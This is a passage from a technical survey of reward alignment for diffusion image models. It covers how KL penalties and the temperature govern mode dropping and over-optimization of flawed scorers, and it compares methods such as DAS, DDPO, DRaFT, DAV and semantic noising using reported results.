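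$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{tar}) = \log\frac{1}{m}$$

Dropping nine of ten equal modes raises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{tar})$, the divergence that fine-tuning minimizes, by only 2.3 nats. But it makes $\mathrm{KL}(p_{tar}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ infinite, because the target has probability where the model has none. The first is called the reverse, or mode-seeking, KL, and the second the forward, or mode-covering, KL.

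The difference appears when we fit a single bell curve to a target made of two equal bell curves with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4.

| Fitted curve | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, variance 1: matches one mode | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Mean 0, variance 17: spans both modes | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The reverse KL is lower for the curve that misses half the target, while the forward KL is lower for the wide curve. However, 37% of the wide curve's samples land between −2 and 2, where the target has only 2%.

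Dropping modes and keeping only a fraction $m$ of the target's mass incurs a penalty of $\alpha\log(1/m)$ in reward units, which is tiny at the temperatures in use. For the aesthetic score, Kim and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ in DAS and appear to have used the same coefficient for their KL-penalized fine-tuning. At that value, losing nine of ten equal modes lowers the objective $J$ by 0.023 aesthetic points, while fine-tuning typically gains more than one point.

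A diffusion network is far more flexible than one bell curve, and the base model starts out with every mode of the target. So the shape of the network does not force it to drop modes, but the optimizer can still lose them. Suppose the target has two equal modes, A and B, and the model makes A with probability $w$. If training adjusts the log-odds $s = \log(w/(1-w))$, the slope of the reverse KL is

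$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathrm{KL} = w(1-w)\,s$$

The slope falls from 0.20 at $w = 0.9$ to 0.007 at $w = 0.999$, so the pull back toward B nearly vanishes when B is almost gone. It also becomes noisy, since at $w = 0.999$ a batch of 256 images, the size Kim and colleagues used, would contain no B image 77% of the time.

Losing modes reduces diversity, but it lowers mean quality only if the remaining modes are worse than average. In the three-type population of the previous section, the tilted target at $\beta = 2$ has a mean quality of 5.18, with 34% good images and 25% exploits. A model that made only good images would have a quality of 7 and be 1.08 nats from this target, while one that made only exploits would have a quality of 3 and be 1.38 nats away. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two models differ in $J$ by just 0.15 reward points. Exploits have the highest reward, so a training method that raises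 the probability of samples scoring above average may well end up producing only exploits, but the KL direction alone does not guarantee this.

### The Gaussian-mixture experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the argument on a problem small enough for the target to be known. They trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and tilted it with one of two rewards:

$$r(X,Y) = -\frac{X^2}{100} - Y^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad r(X,Y) = -X^2 - \frac{(Y-1)^2}{10}$$

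Each reward is steep along one axis and nearly flat along the other. For the reward on the left with $\alpha = 1$, the tilt multiplies a point's odds relative to the centre by 0.78 if the point is five units away along $X$, but by 0.02 if it is two units away along $Y$. The tilt therefore leaves a row of separate clusters, and a good method should sample all of them.

One experiment compared reinforcement learning, direct backpropagation through the reward, approximate guidance and DAS using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least average distance that one set of samples would have to travel to become the other. Missing a mode raises this distance sharply, because some samples must then cross the gap between modes. The two fine-tuning methods, reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation, both missed modes. Approximate guidance got low rewards, while DAS sampled every mode and had the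 smallest distance to the target. DAS also came closest to the target in another test, where the data lay on a three-dimensional spiral sheet called the "Swiss roll".

These experiments show that fine-tuning can fail to match the tilted target even in two dimensions. Because their reward is correct by definition, not a proxy for some other quality, they do not show that a method that matches the target avoids exploiting a flawed scorer.

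### Initialization and parameterization

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues address a difficulty with the mode-seeking argument. Diffusion-based samplers train a diffusion model from scratch to match a target density, using the same reverse KL along the denoising path. With the usual noise process, their objective is identical to that of direct backpropagation with a KL penalty. Yet one such method, the denoising diffusion sampler (DDS), finds all the modes of simple mixtures.

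DDS differs from fine-tuning in two ways. It starts from random weights, and its network receives the gradient of the target's log-density as an extra input:

$$s_\theta(x_t,t) = \mathrm{NN}_1(x_t,t) + \mathrm{NN}_2(t)\,\nabla\log p_{tar}(x_t)$$

Kim and colleagues separated these differences by training all four combinations on their Gaussian mixtures, with small two-layer networks and 100 denoising steps.

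| Starting weights | Network alone | Network with the target's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Missed modes (this is direct backpropagation with a KL penalty) | Missed modes |
| Random | Missed modes | Found all modes (this is DDS) |

Only the network that started from random weights and received the target's gradient found every mode, and even then DAS was closer to the target in Earth Mover's Distance. Training with the reverse KL can therefore cover all modes, and the risk of missing some depends on how training starts and what information the network receives.

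Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is more prone to collapse because a pretrained model can at first generate only from its own distribution. This can be only part of the explanation, because the tilted target has no modes outside the base model's support. Modes that are rare in the base model would still be hard to find, since they are rarely sampled during training. The experiment also doesn't provide a fix for image models. Training one from random weights would discard what the base model learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, which is the reason to start from a base model.

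### What KL penalties do on image rewards

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which fine-tunes diffusion models by backpropagating the reward. Kim and colleagues used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 epochs. By the end of training, the reward had mostly collapsed, even with a KL penalty, and the images were unrecognizable. Kim and colleagues used checkpoints from before the collapse for their comparisons. Even these checkpoints had high target rewards but low diversity and weak scores on other rewards.

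The final collapse differs from over-optimization, where the target reward keeps rising. If the reward falls below the base model's, the base model has a higher $J$ because its KL penalty is zero. No temperature could make the collapsed model optimal, so the cause must be unstable training. Using an earlier checkpoint leaves out fine-tuning's worst result, but the comparison then depends on which one the experimenters chose.

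Over-optimization itself is easier to see in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 training runs reported in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The target reward is the aesthetic score, the held-out reward is ImageReward, and the prompts are 40 animal names or similarly simple prompts. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance, a learned measure of how different two images look. DDPO (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, and DRaFT (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) backpropagates the reward gradient.

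| Method and epochs | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| DDPO, 100 | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 18.1 |
| DDPO, 200 | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| DDPO, 300 | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 54.2 |
| DDPO, 400 | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 72.2 |
| DDPO, 500 | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 90.3 |
| DDPO with KL, 400 | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 82.7 |
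| DRaFT, 42 | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| DRaFT with KL, 2,000 | 6.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 220.0 |

DDPO without a penalty shows the usual over-optimization pattern. ImageReward rises slightly over the first 100 epochs and then falls, while the aesthetic score climbs until epoch 400. Between epochs 400 and 500, the aesthetic score stops rising and ImageReward drops by another 0.72.

The KL penalty did little for DDPO. At epoch 400, the penalized run has about the same aesthetic score and diversity as the unpenalized one. Its ImageReward is 0.19 higher, but the standard deviation of DDPO's ImageReward across three random seeds was 1.01, so this difference could be chance. The penalty used $\alpha = 0.3$, far above the 0.01 in DAS, so a weak penalty is not an obvious explanation for the small effect.

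With DRaFT, the penalty slowed training enormously and preserved more diversity, but it did not preserve ImageReward. The penalized DRaFT run has a similar aesthetic score to DDPO at epoch 300 and more varied images, but its ImageReward is 0.23, compared with 0.67 for DDPO. A model can therefore over-optimize while its images remain fairly diverse, so mode dropping cannot be the whole explanation. Scorer errors, unstable gradients or both may account for the rest.

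The images show several kinds of damage:

- For the prompt "crocodile", Kim and colleagues found that images from DDPO and penalized AlignProp varied less in colour, background and the animal's appearance, and looked unlike the base model's crocodiles.
- Lee and colleagues saw the same backgrounds recur in the output of DDPO and DRaFT.
- In an online setting, where a learned stand-in for the scorer supplies the reward, a method that uses AlignProp with a KL penalty distorted the animals' features.

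Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes TDPO, which changes the reinforcement-learning procedure to avoid over-optimization without a KL term or early stopping. In Kim and colleagues' tests, TDPO still over-optimized the aesthetic score and gained too little on PickScore. Lee and colleagues measured an aesthetic score of 6.78 for it, an ImageReward of 0.51 and a diversity of 0.39, the lowest of any method in their main comparison. DDPO scored 6.83, 0.27 and 0.48 on the same measures, so TDPO seems to have traded diversity for a better held-out score, though the spread between seeds is wide here too.

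Many newer reinforcement-learning methods for image models adapt GRPO, an algorithm from language-model training. Lee and colleagues credit these methods with strong gains in reward but note that they mainly aim to maximize reward, not to prevent over-optimization. Lee and colleagues did not test these methods, so the results above provide little evidence about how a KL penalty works with them.

### Fine-tuning methods built for the tilted target

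A practical KL penalty differs from the one in $J$ because nobody can easily compute the probability of a finished image. Fine-tuning methods add up the divergence at each denoising step instead, which gives the KL between whole denoising paths. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{tar}(x_{0:T})\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{tar}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{pre}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

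Here $p_{tar}(x_{0:T})$ is the base model's path distribution, reweighted by the reward of the final image. The extra term penalizes the model when its paths to a given image are distributed differently from the target's. It is zero if the model matches the tilted target along the whole path, so in principle it does no harm.

A subtler problem comes from the starting noise. Fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but usually keeps the distribution of $x_T$ fixed. Under that restriction, the best image distribution is

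$$p^*(x_0) = p_{pre}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{pre}\big[e^{-V_T(x_T)}\mid x_0\big]$$

where $V_T$ is the value function. The last factor penalizes images that tend to come from promising noise. If $x_T$ tells us nothing about $x_0$, the value function is constant and $p^*$ is the tilted target. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the noise determines the image, so $V_T(x_T) = r(x_0)/\alpha$. The reward then cancels and $p^*$ is the base model. This error weakens the tilt, so it cannot by itself cause over-optimization, but it does mean that a KL-penalized objective may not have the advertised optimum.

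*Adjoint Matching* (2025), by Carles Domingo-Enrich, Michal Drozdzal and colleagues, removes the error by fine-tuning with a "memoryless" noise schedule, under which the starting noise and the final image are independent. It then trains the model toward the tilted target using the gradient of the reward. In 2024, Zhen Liu and colleagues had trained toward the same target with GFlowNets, which teach a generator to sample in proportion to a given score. Lee and colleagues credit both approaches with improving performance while mitigating over-optimization, so the failure of AlignProp with a KL penalty does not show that all fine-tuning fails.

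Both approaches need a scorer with usable gradients. Newer scorers built on vision-language models are often more accurate than CLIP-based ones, but some generate reasoning in text before giving a score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often makes it impractical to pass gradients back to the image. It also notes that most scorers take pixels as input while latent diffusion models work on compressed images, which complicates training with reward gradients.

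### Training on samples found by search

Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, replaces the reverse KL with the forward one. Each round of training has two steps:

1. **Search.** The current model generates images while a test-time search steers it toward higher reward. At every denoising step the search draws four candidates with gradient guidance, weights them by look-ahead reward, and resamples one. It discounts the reward at early, noisy steps, where the predicted image is least reliable.
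2. **Training.** The model learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found, by ordinary maximum likelihood. This amounts to minimizing the forward KL from the search distribution to the model, so the model pays heavily for any mode of the search results that it ignores.

A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Both methods can run the search again after training, which takes more computation per image. The results are averages over three seeds, from 100 epochs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the target reward.

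| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DAS (no training) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DAV reached a much higher aesthetic score than DDPO or DRaFT, produced slightly more diverse images, and kept ImageReward at about the base model's level. The same pattern appeared when Lee and colleagues trained a model that designs DNA sequences. DAV's target score was 7.71 and DDPO's was 7.51, while diversity was 87.9 for DAV, 49.1 for DDPO and 111.6 for the untrained model. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning loses more diversity than a high reward requires.

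Even so, DAV lost diversity that DAS kept, despite its mode-covering loss. A likely reason is that its target keeps moving. Each round tilts the current model rather than the base model, so if every step were exact and undiscounted, the model after $k$ rounds would be

$$p_k(x) \propto p_{pre}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The tilt strength would grow with every round, and the number of rounds would set the temperature as much as $\alpha$ does. In practice each round makes only one small update, so the tilt grows much more slowly. An ablation also suggests that the tilt builds up over rounds. When Lee and colleagues kept searching from the base model instead of the updated one, the aesthetic score did not rise. DAV's high scores thus come from repeated tilting, so they do not show what happens when a model is trained to match one fixed tilted target.

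An aesthetic score of 9.18 is also far above the usual range of 4 to 7. ImageReward, a held-out reward, was no higher at that score than for the base model. Training DAV took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, although the trained model generates images with the usual amount of compute.

DAV also over-optimizes when its settings are aggressive. Lowering $\alpha$ raised the aesthetic score, but very small values reduced ImageReward, CLIPScore and diversity. Too many training steps per round also hurt alignment and diversity, and using many search candidates could lower ImageReward and CLIPScore. More candidates should bring the search closer to its tilted distribution, so this last result is consistent with some of the damage coming from the reward itself.

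## How the temperature sets the amount of exploitation

How far a flawed scorer can distort the images depends on the temperature $\alpha$. In the KL-regularized objective, $\alpha$ is an exchange rate between reward points and nats, because moving one nat further from the base model pays off only if it brings in at least $\alpha$ points. As the tilt gets stronger, the mean reward grows at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_\beta(r)$ and the KL divergence at the rate $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(r)$. For any scorer and any base model, then,

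$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\beta} = \alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tilt moves the distribution away from the base model until another nat of KL divergence would add only 0.5 points of expected reward, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ it continues until another nat would add only 0.01 points.

The temperature also determines when exploits take over. Suppose the base model makes one exploit for every $N$ ordinary images, and exploits score $\Delta$ points higher. The tilt multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$, so the two become equally common at

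$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta}{\log N}$$

In the three-type population, where $\Delta = 2$ and $N = 89$, exploits become as common as ordinary images at $\alpha = 0.45$. If exploits were one in a million, this would happen at $\alpha = 0.14$. Rarity therefore gives little protection when the temperature is small. At $\alpha = 0.01$, exploits with a two-point advantage outnumber ordinary images unless the base model makes fewer than one exploit per $e^{200}$ ordinary images.

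### The exchange rate for Gaussian rewards

To turn a temperature into a gain in score, we need to know how much the scores vary. If the base model's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the formulas from the jointly Gaussian case apply, with the reward itself in place of quality. Writing $\lambda = s/\alpha$ for the tilt strength in units of the standard deviation,

$$\text{shift} = \frac{s^2}{\alpha} = \lambda s, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{2\alpha^2} = \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

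Unlike $\alpha$, $\lambda$ has no units, so it means the same thing for an aesthetic score and for PickScore.

Best-of-$n$ has no temperature, but it fits on the same scale. Let $U$ be the percentile of an image's reward among the base model's outputs. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of an image at percentile $U$ by $nU^{n-1}$, and for the largest of $n$ draws the average of $\log U$ is $-1/n$. Hence

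$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This holds for any continuous reward. Ties between images make the divergence smaller, so it was only 1.48 nats for best-of-16 in the three-type population.

The table uses $s = 0.486$, the standard deviation of the LAION aesthetic score that Karczewski and colleagues measured over images from their ImageNet model.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Shift in mean score | KL (nats) |
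|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Tilt, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.24 | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| Tilt, $\lambda = 4$ | 0.12 | 1.94 | 8.0 |
| Best-of-4 | – | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | – | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-100 | – | 1.22 | 3.62 |

A Gaussian tilt would gain 0.93 points at a divergence of 1.84 nats, which is the largest gain possible there, and best-of-16 gets 92% of it. Drawing more samples strengthens the tilt slowly, and matching $\lambda = 4$ would take close to 20,000 draws.

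### The temperatures that DAS uses

Kim and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ for the aesthetic score and $\alpha = 0.0001$ for PickScore, on the scale where PickScore is about 0.2. With $s = 0.486$, the aesthetic setting implies a shift of about 24 points and a KL near 1,200 nats. The aesthetic scale spans only nine points, so no sampler can raise the mean by that much. A single selection among 16 particles can make an image at most 16 times as likely, which caps the KL at $\log 16$, or 2.8 nats. DAS can exceed that cap because it resamples repeatedly and guides its particles with gradients.

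This calculation is only illustrative, because DAS ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with text prompts, where the spread may differ, and no real score stays Gaussian so far from its mean. The mismatch remains if we use measured gains instead of the assumed spread. In the Gaussian case, the KL is the gain divided by $2\alpha$. DAS gained 1.82 aesthetic points over the base model in Lee and colleagues' tests. If it had reached the target at $\alpha = 0.01$, the KL would have been 91 nats, and the base model's scores would have had a standard deviation of only 0.135. With $s = 0.486$ instead, the same gain corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.13$ and a KL of about 7 nats. For PickScore, Kim and colleagues report a rise from 0.220 to 0.256 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which would mean 180 nats at $\alpha = 0.0001$. DAS therefore did not achieve the tilt set by its stated temperature, and its images do not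 show what exact sampling at $\alpha = 0.01$ would produce.

One reason is that selection stops responding to the temperature once $\alpha$ is small. Among 16 Gaussian scores with this spread, the best beats the runner-up by 0.23 points on average. At $\alpha = 0.01$, that gap makes its weight about $e^{23}$, or ten billion, times larger, so lowering $\alpha$ further doesn't change the selection. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) proves that guidance computed from a finite set of candidates similarly reduces to steering toward the best one as the tilt strength goes to infinity. In DAS, a small $\alpha$ still matters because it scales the reward gradient in the proposal and so acts as a step size.

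The convergence proof for DAS doesn't show that 16 particles are enough at these temperatures. It requires bounded gradients of the look-ahead reward, which Kim and colleagues say commonly holds in practice unless $\alpha$ is extremely small. Their bound on the sampler's variance also contains a factor of at least $e^{4R/\alpha}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and a range of only three points, this factor is at least $e^{1200}$, though the true variance may be far smaller than the bound.

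### How DAS chooses its temperature

Kim and colleagues recommend a two-stage grid search, typically with four particles and 100 denoising steps. They first try $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, then values between 0.3 and 5 times the best of these. Their rule for the plausible range is that the push from the reward gradient should be between a fifth and five times as large as classifier guidance, the usual push toward the prompt. This keeps the steps at a sensible size but only loosely limits the distance from the base model, because it allows a 25-fold range of $\alpha$, over which the Gaussian KL varies 625-fold.

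Searching for a temperature takes little compute because DAS needs no training, but the search makes the results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues say only that they chose the temperature by empirical performance and convergence behaviour. If they judged the candidates partly by ImageReward or by looking at the pictures, the search screened out temperatures that over-optimize, much as early stopping does for fine-tuning. If they used only the target reward, the good held-out scores are stronger evidence that DAS avoids over-optimization. They publish no sweep of $\alpha$, so readers cannot see how quickly the held-out scores fall on either side of the chosen value.

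The search also affects the comparison with fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues ran the fine-tuning baselines with minimal changes to their published settings. The penalized AlignProp run apparently used the same $\alpha = 0.01$ as DAS, which subtracts only one reward point for every 100 nats, so the model could move very far before the penalty mattered. If DAS stays within 10 nats or so at the same nominal value, the two methods have very different effective temperatures. Some of the over-optimization in the penalized model may then be the expected result of its objective.

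Weights on several rewards also change the temperature. Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward

$$w\cdot\text{aesthetic score} + (1-w)\cdot 20\cdot\text{CLIPScore}$$

with $\alpha = 0.005$. The effective temperature is $0.005/w$ for the aesthetic score and $0.005/(20(1-w))$ for CLIPScore, so changing $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the CLIPScore tilt five times weaker. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS drew the dog consistently only at aesthetic weights below 0.9.

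### One aesthetic tilt at many strengths

Karczewski and colleagues varied the strength of a single aesthetic tilt and compared several samplers aimed at it. Their own method, semantic noising, produces a tilt by conditioning the generator on a noisy description of the image. Let $\phi(x)$ be the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one, and let the generator see

$$\tilde z = \tau\,\phi(x) + \sqrt{\tau}\,\epsilon$$

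where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and a larger $\tau$ means a clearer description. By Bayes' rule, the images that fit a chosen value $\tilde z = v$ follow

$$p(x \mid \tilde z = v) \;\propto\; p_{pre}(x)\,e^{-\|v-\tau\phi(x)\|^2/2\tau} \;\propto\; p_{pre}(x)\,e^{\,v\cdot\phi(x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

The last term is constant because $\phi(x)$ has length one, which leaves an exact exponential tilt by the linear reward $v\cdot\phi(x)$. The LAION aesthetic score is also linear in $\phi(x)$, so setting $v$ to $\lambda/s$ times the score's weights gives the tilted target at $\alpha = s/\lambda$.

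To sample from the tilted target, the method uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, to generate an image together with its CLIP vector. The vector has its own noise level, independent of the image's. At each denoising step, the sampler adds $v$ to the rescaled noisy vector and treats the vector as slightly less noisy. The method needs no gradients or extra particles, so generating a tilted image takes as much compute as generating an ordinary one.

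The comparison includes three other methods on the same model: best-of-16, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), and Feynman–Kac steering (FKS). DPS adds the gradient of the look-ahead reward at every step. FKS is an SMC sampler that resamples particles but doesn't guide them. It was tested with three look-ahead rewards, which score the predicted image, four sampled completions of the particle, or the predicted CLIP vector (the "semantic" version). Each method generated 64 images for each of 24 classes.

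The results were checked with MUSIQ and NIMA, two aesthetic predictors that do not use CLIP. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to a real photograph of the same class in the feature space of another network, DINOv2. Real photographs held out from the comparison set have a precision of 0.87. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between images of the same class.

| Method | LAION score | MUSIQ | NIMA | Precision | Diversity | GPU-seconds per image |
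|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 | about 5 |
| DPS, $\lambda = 3.5$ | 5.47 | 4.36 | 4.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| FKS, predicted image, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.84 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 5.4 |
| FKS, four completions, $\lambda = 4$ | 5.56 | 4.69 | 5.02 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 32 |
| FKS, semantic, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.46 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
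| Semantic noising, $\lambda = 3.5$ | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DPS, $\lambda = 5$ | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| FKS, semantic, $\lambda = 10$ | 5.79 | 4.92 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Semantic noising, $\lambda = 12$ | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

FKS used 16 particles throughout. The four-completions row comes from an earlier, smaller run, with eight images per class.

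Different methods gave very different results at the same $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, or $\alpha \approx 0.05$, FKS with the predicted image reached a LAION score of 5.17, semantic FKS reached 5.79, and DPS exceeded 6.0. FKS with the predicted image did worse at $\lambda = 10$ than at 0.5, probably because a stronger tilt gives more weight to misleading early scores. Some of the FKS gains also have little to do with $\lambda$. Karczewski and colleagues reported the highest-scoring of the 16 final particles, which helps explain why semantic FKS gained 0.75 points at $\lambda = 1$, where the Gaussian formula gives 0.49.

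The Gaussian formula overestimates the other gains. At $\lambda = 3.5$ it predicts a shift of 1.70 points, but semantic noising achieved 0.66. For best-of-16 it predicts 0.86, and the measured shift was 0.70. The main reason is probably that 0.486 is the standard deviation over all 24 classes, while the tilt works inside each class. The best-of-16 result implies a within-class standard deviation of about 0.40, which lowers the prediction for $\lambda = 3.5$ to about 1.1. Semantic noising also tilts by the score of the generated CLIP vector, which within a class has a correlation of only 0.70 with the score of the finished picture. Allowing for this lowers the prediction further, to about 0.8. For text-to-image models, the relevant spread is likewise the one among images for a single prompt.

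The sampler does not seem to cause the shortfall. Karczewski and colleagues estimated the exact tilt by reweighting 1,024 untilted images per class, and semantic noising matched it in LAION score and precision up to $\lambda = 3.5$. The estimate is rough at that strength because the effective sample size is only 18 images per class, and they did not estimate stronger tilts. The exact tilt did little visible harm up to that strength, with precision falling from 0.62 to 0.59 while MUSIQ rose by 0.55 and NIMA by 0.71. At $\lambda = 3.5$, semantic noising roughly matched best-of-16 in LAION score and precision with a sixteenth of the compute.

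Stronger tilts reduce realism. At $\lambda = 12$, semantic noising raised all three aesthetic scores further, but its precision fell to 0.51. Semantic FKS reached almost the same LAION score with a precision of 0.58, so part of the loss in semantic noising probably comes from the sampler rather than the target. At $\lambda = 10$, the generated CLIP vectors scored about nine within-class standard deviations above the untilted average, and the pictures no longer followed them closely. The cosine similarity between the generated vectors and the CLIP vectors of the finished pictures was 0.72, down from 0.81 at $\lambda = 3.5$. FKS does not feed the network shifted inputs, and its outputs kept a similarity of 0.84.

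The two extra predictors, MUSIQ and NIMA, are not fully independent checks, because they learned from the same photography-contest ratings as the LAION predictor. No human raters judged the images. The predictors still show a large difference between samplers. DPS at $\lambda = 5$ raised the LAION score by 1.12 and MUSIQ by 0.23, while semantic noising at $\lambda = 12$ raised them by 1.10 and 0.91 at the same precision. Following the scorer's gradient evidently raises the CLIP-based score without raising MUSIQ much. The amount of exploitation therefore depends on how a sampler reaches a given score as well as on the score itself. At $\lambda = 40$, DPS had a precision of only 0.27.

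Even within semantic noising, $\lambda$ does not fully determine the tilt. The small increase in assumed clarity should not change the target, because the CLIP vector has a fixed length, but different increases produced different gains in score, and some kept the image in its class better than others. Karczewski and colleagues chose the value by looking at samples. They measured such errors more precisely in a second experiment, on a molecule generator whose output probabilities can be computed. At weak nominal strengths, that model moved the chosen chemical property 50% to 54% as far as the exact tilt would. At a nominal strength of five standard deviations, its shift matched that of best-of-58 sampling, which would be only about 2.3 standard deviations for a Gaussian property.

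In another of their experiments, they tilted Kandinsky 2.2, a text-to-image model, toward the CLIP vector of a painting. For a fixed random seed, the sampled vector barely changed as the strength rose, until it jumped about half the distance to the painting within a narrow range. For one picture of a fox, the jump came between strengths of 0.045 and 0.05. At the best strength, 48% of the tilted images matched both their prompt and their painting better than any of the 11 alternatives, compared with 89% when the two vectors were simply blended. The blended vectors gave better pictures even though the tilt has the smallest KL divergence of any method for a given average closeness to the painting.

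### Other sweeps of temperature

When researchers increase the strength of other methods, the target reward usually rises and some other measure eventually falls. In *NoiseTilt* (2026), the strength setting runs from 0, ordinary random sampling, to 1, which always takes the direction that raises the reward. In an experiment that steered toward the aesthetic score with 25 network evaluations per image, moderate values raised that score and largely preserved PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the prompt-matching measure VQAScore, while very large values lowered the held-out rewards.

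*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) varies temperature and correction strength together on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Combining a low temperature with a strong correction led to aggressive optimization and less stable sampling. According to the paper, the stable region may shift with a different base model, sampler or reward, so a temperature copied from another set-up is not a safe default. The sweep tracked only the distribution of aesthetic scores, so it cannot show whether the images improved as the scores rose.

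The point where over-optimization appears to start can depend on which held-out reward is measured. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) sweeps $\beta$ while training a one-step image generator on HPSv2. As $\beta$ rose, HPSv2, the aesthetic score and ImageReward all improved, while CLIPScore gradually declined. PickScore peaked at $\beta = 5$, even though it shares a backbone with HPSv2. A developer watching only ImageReward would have kept raising $\beta$. Training only on the generator's own samples, with no anchor to reference data, severely degraded most metrics.

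During fine-tuning, the effect of the temperature is also hard to separate from the speed of training. *Nabla-R2D3* (2025) tests a 3D generator at $\beta$ = 500,000, 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. Larger values converged faster, but the objects matched their prompts less well and drifted further from the base model. A higher learning rate had the same effects. Differences between values of $\beta$ after a fixed number of updates therefore partly reflect how far each run has progressed.

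*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical model of choosing among $k$ candidate answers with a flawed reward, where a temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the top scores. With $k = 50$, the error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, and this best temperature rises as the reward's weights move away from the correct ones. If this result for language models carries over to diffusion models, a less accurate image scorer needs a higher $\alpha$. ImageReward was less accurate on complex prompts than on simple ones in the *DPOK* tests, so in that case a single $\alpha$ for all prompts would tilt too hard on the complex ones.

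## How practical samplers depart from the exact target

DAS is designed to sample from the tilted target, but its samples are tilted far less than its stated temperature implies. The exact target reflects all of the scorer's errors, so a sampler that undershoots the tilt may show less reward hacking. An approximate sampler can also err by producing images that the base model would almost never make. Which error occurs depends on which part of the sampler causes it.

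### The DAS algorithm

DAS works through a chain of intermediate targets, one for each noise level:

$$\pi_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\;p_t(x)\;e^{\lambda_t \hat r(x)/\alpha}$$

Here $p_t$ is the base model's distribution over half-finished images at time $t$, $\hat r$ is the look-ahead reward, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The tempering schedule starts at $\lambda_T = 0$, where the target is plain noise, and ends at $\lambda_0 = 1$, where the predicted image is the actual image and the target is $p_{tar}$. At each step, Kim and colleagues do three things with the particles:

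1. **Propose.** Draw $x_{t-1}$ from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta + \sigma_t^2 g_t,\ \sigma_t^2 I)$, where $g_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\alpha}\nabla \hat r(x_t)$. This is the base model's denoising step with its mean shifted toward higher reward.
2. **Weight.** Multiply the particle's weight by

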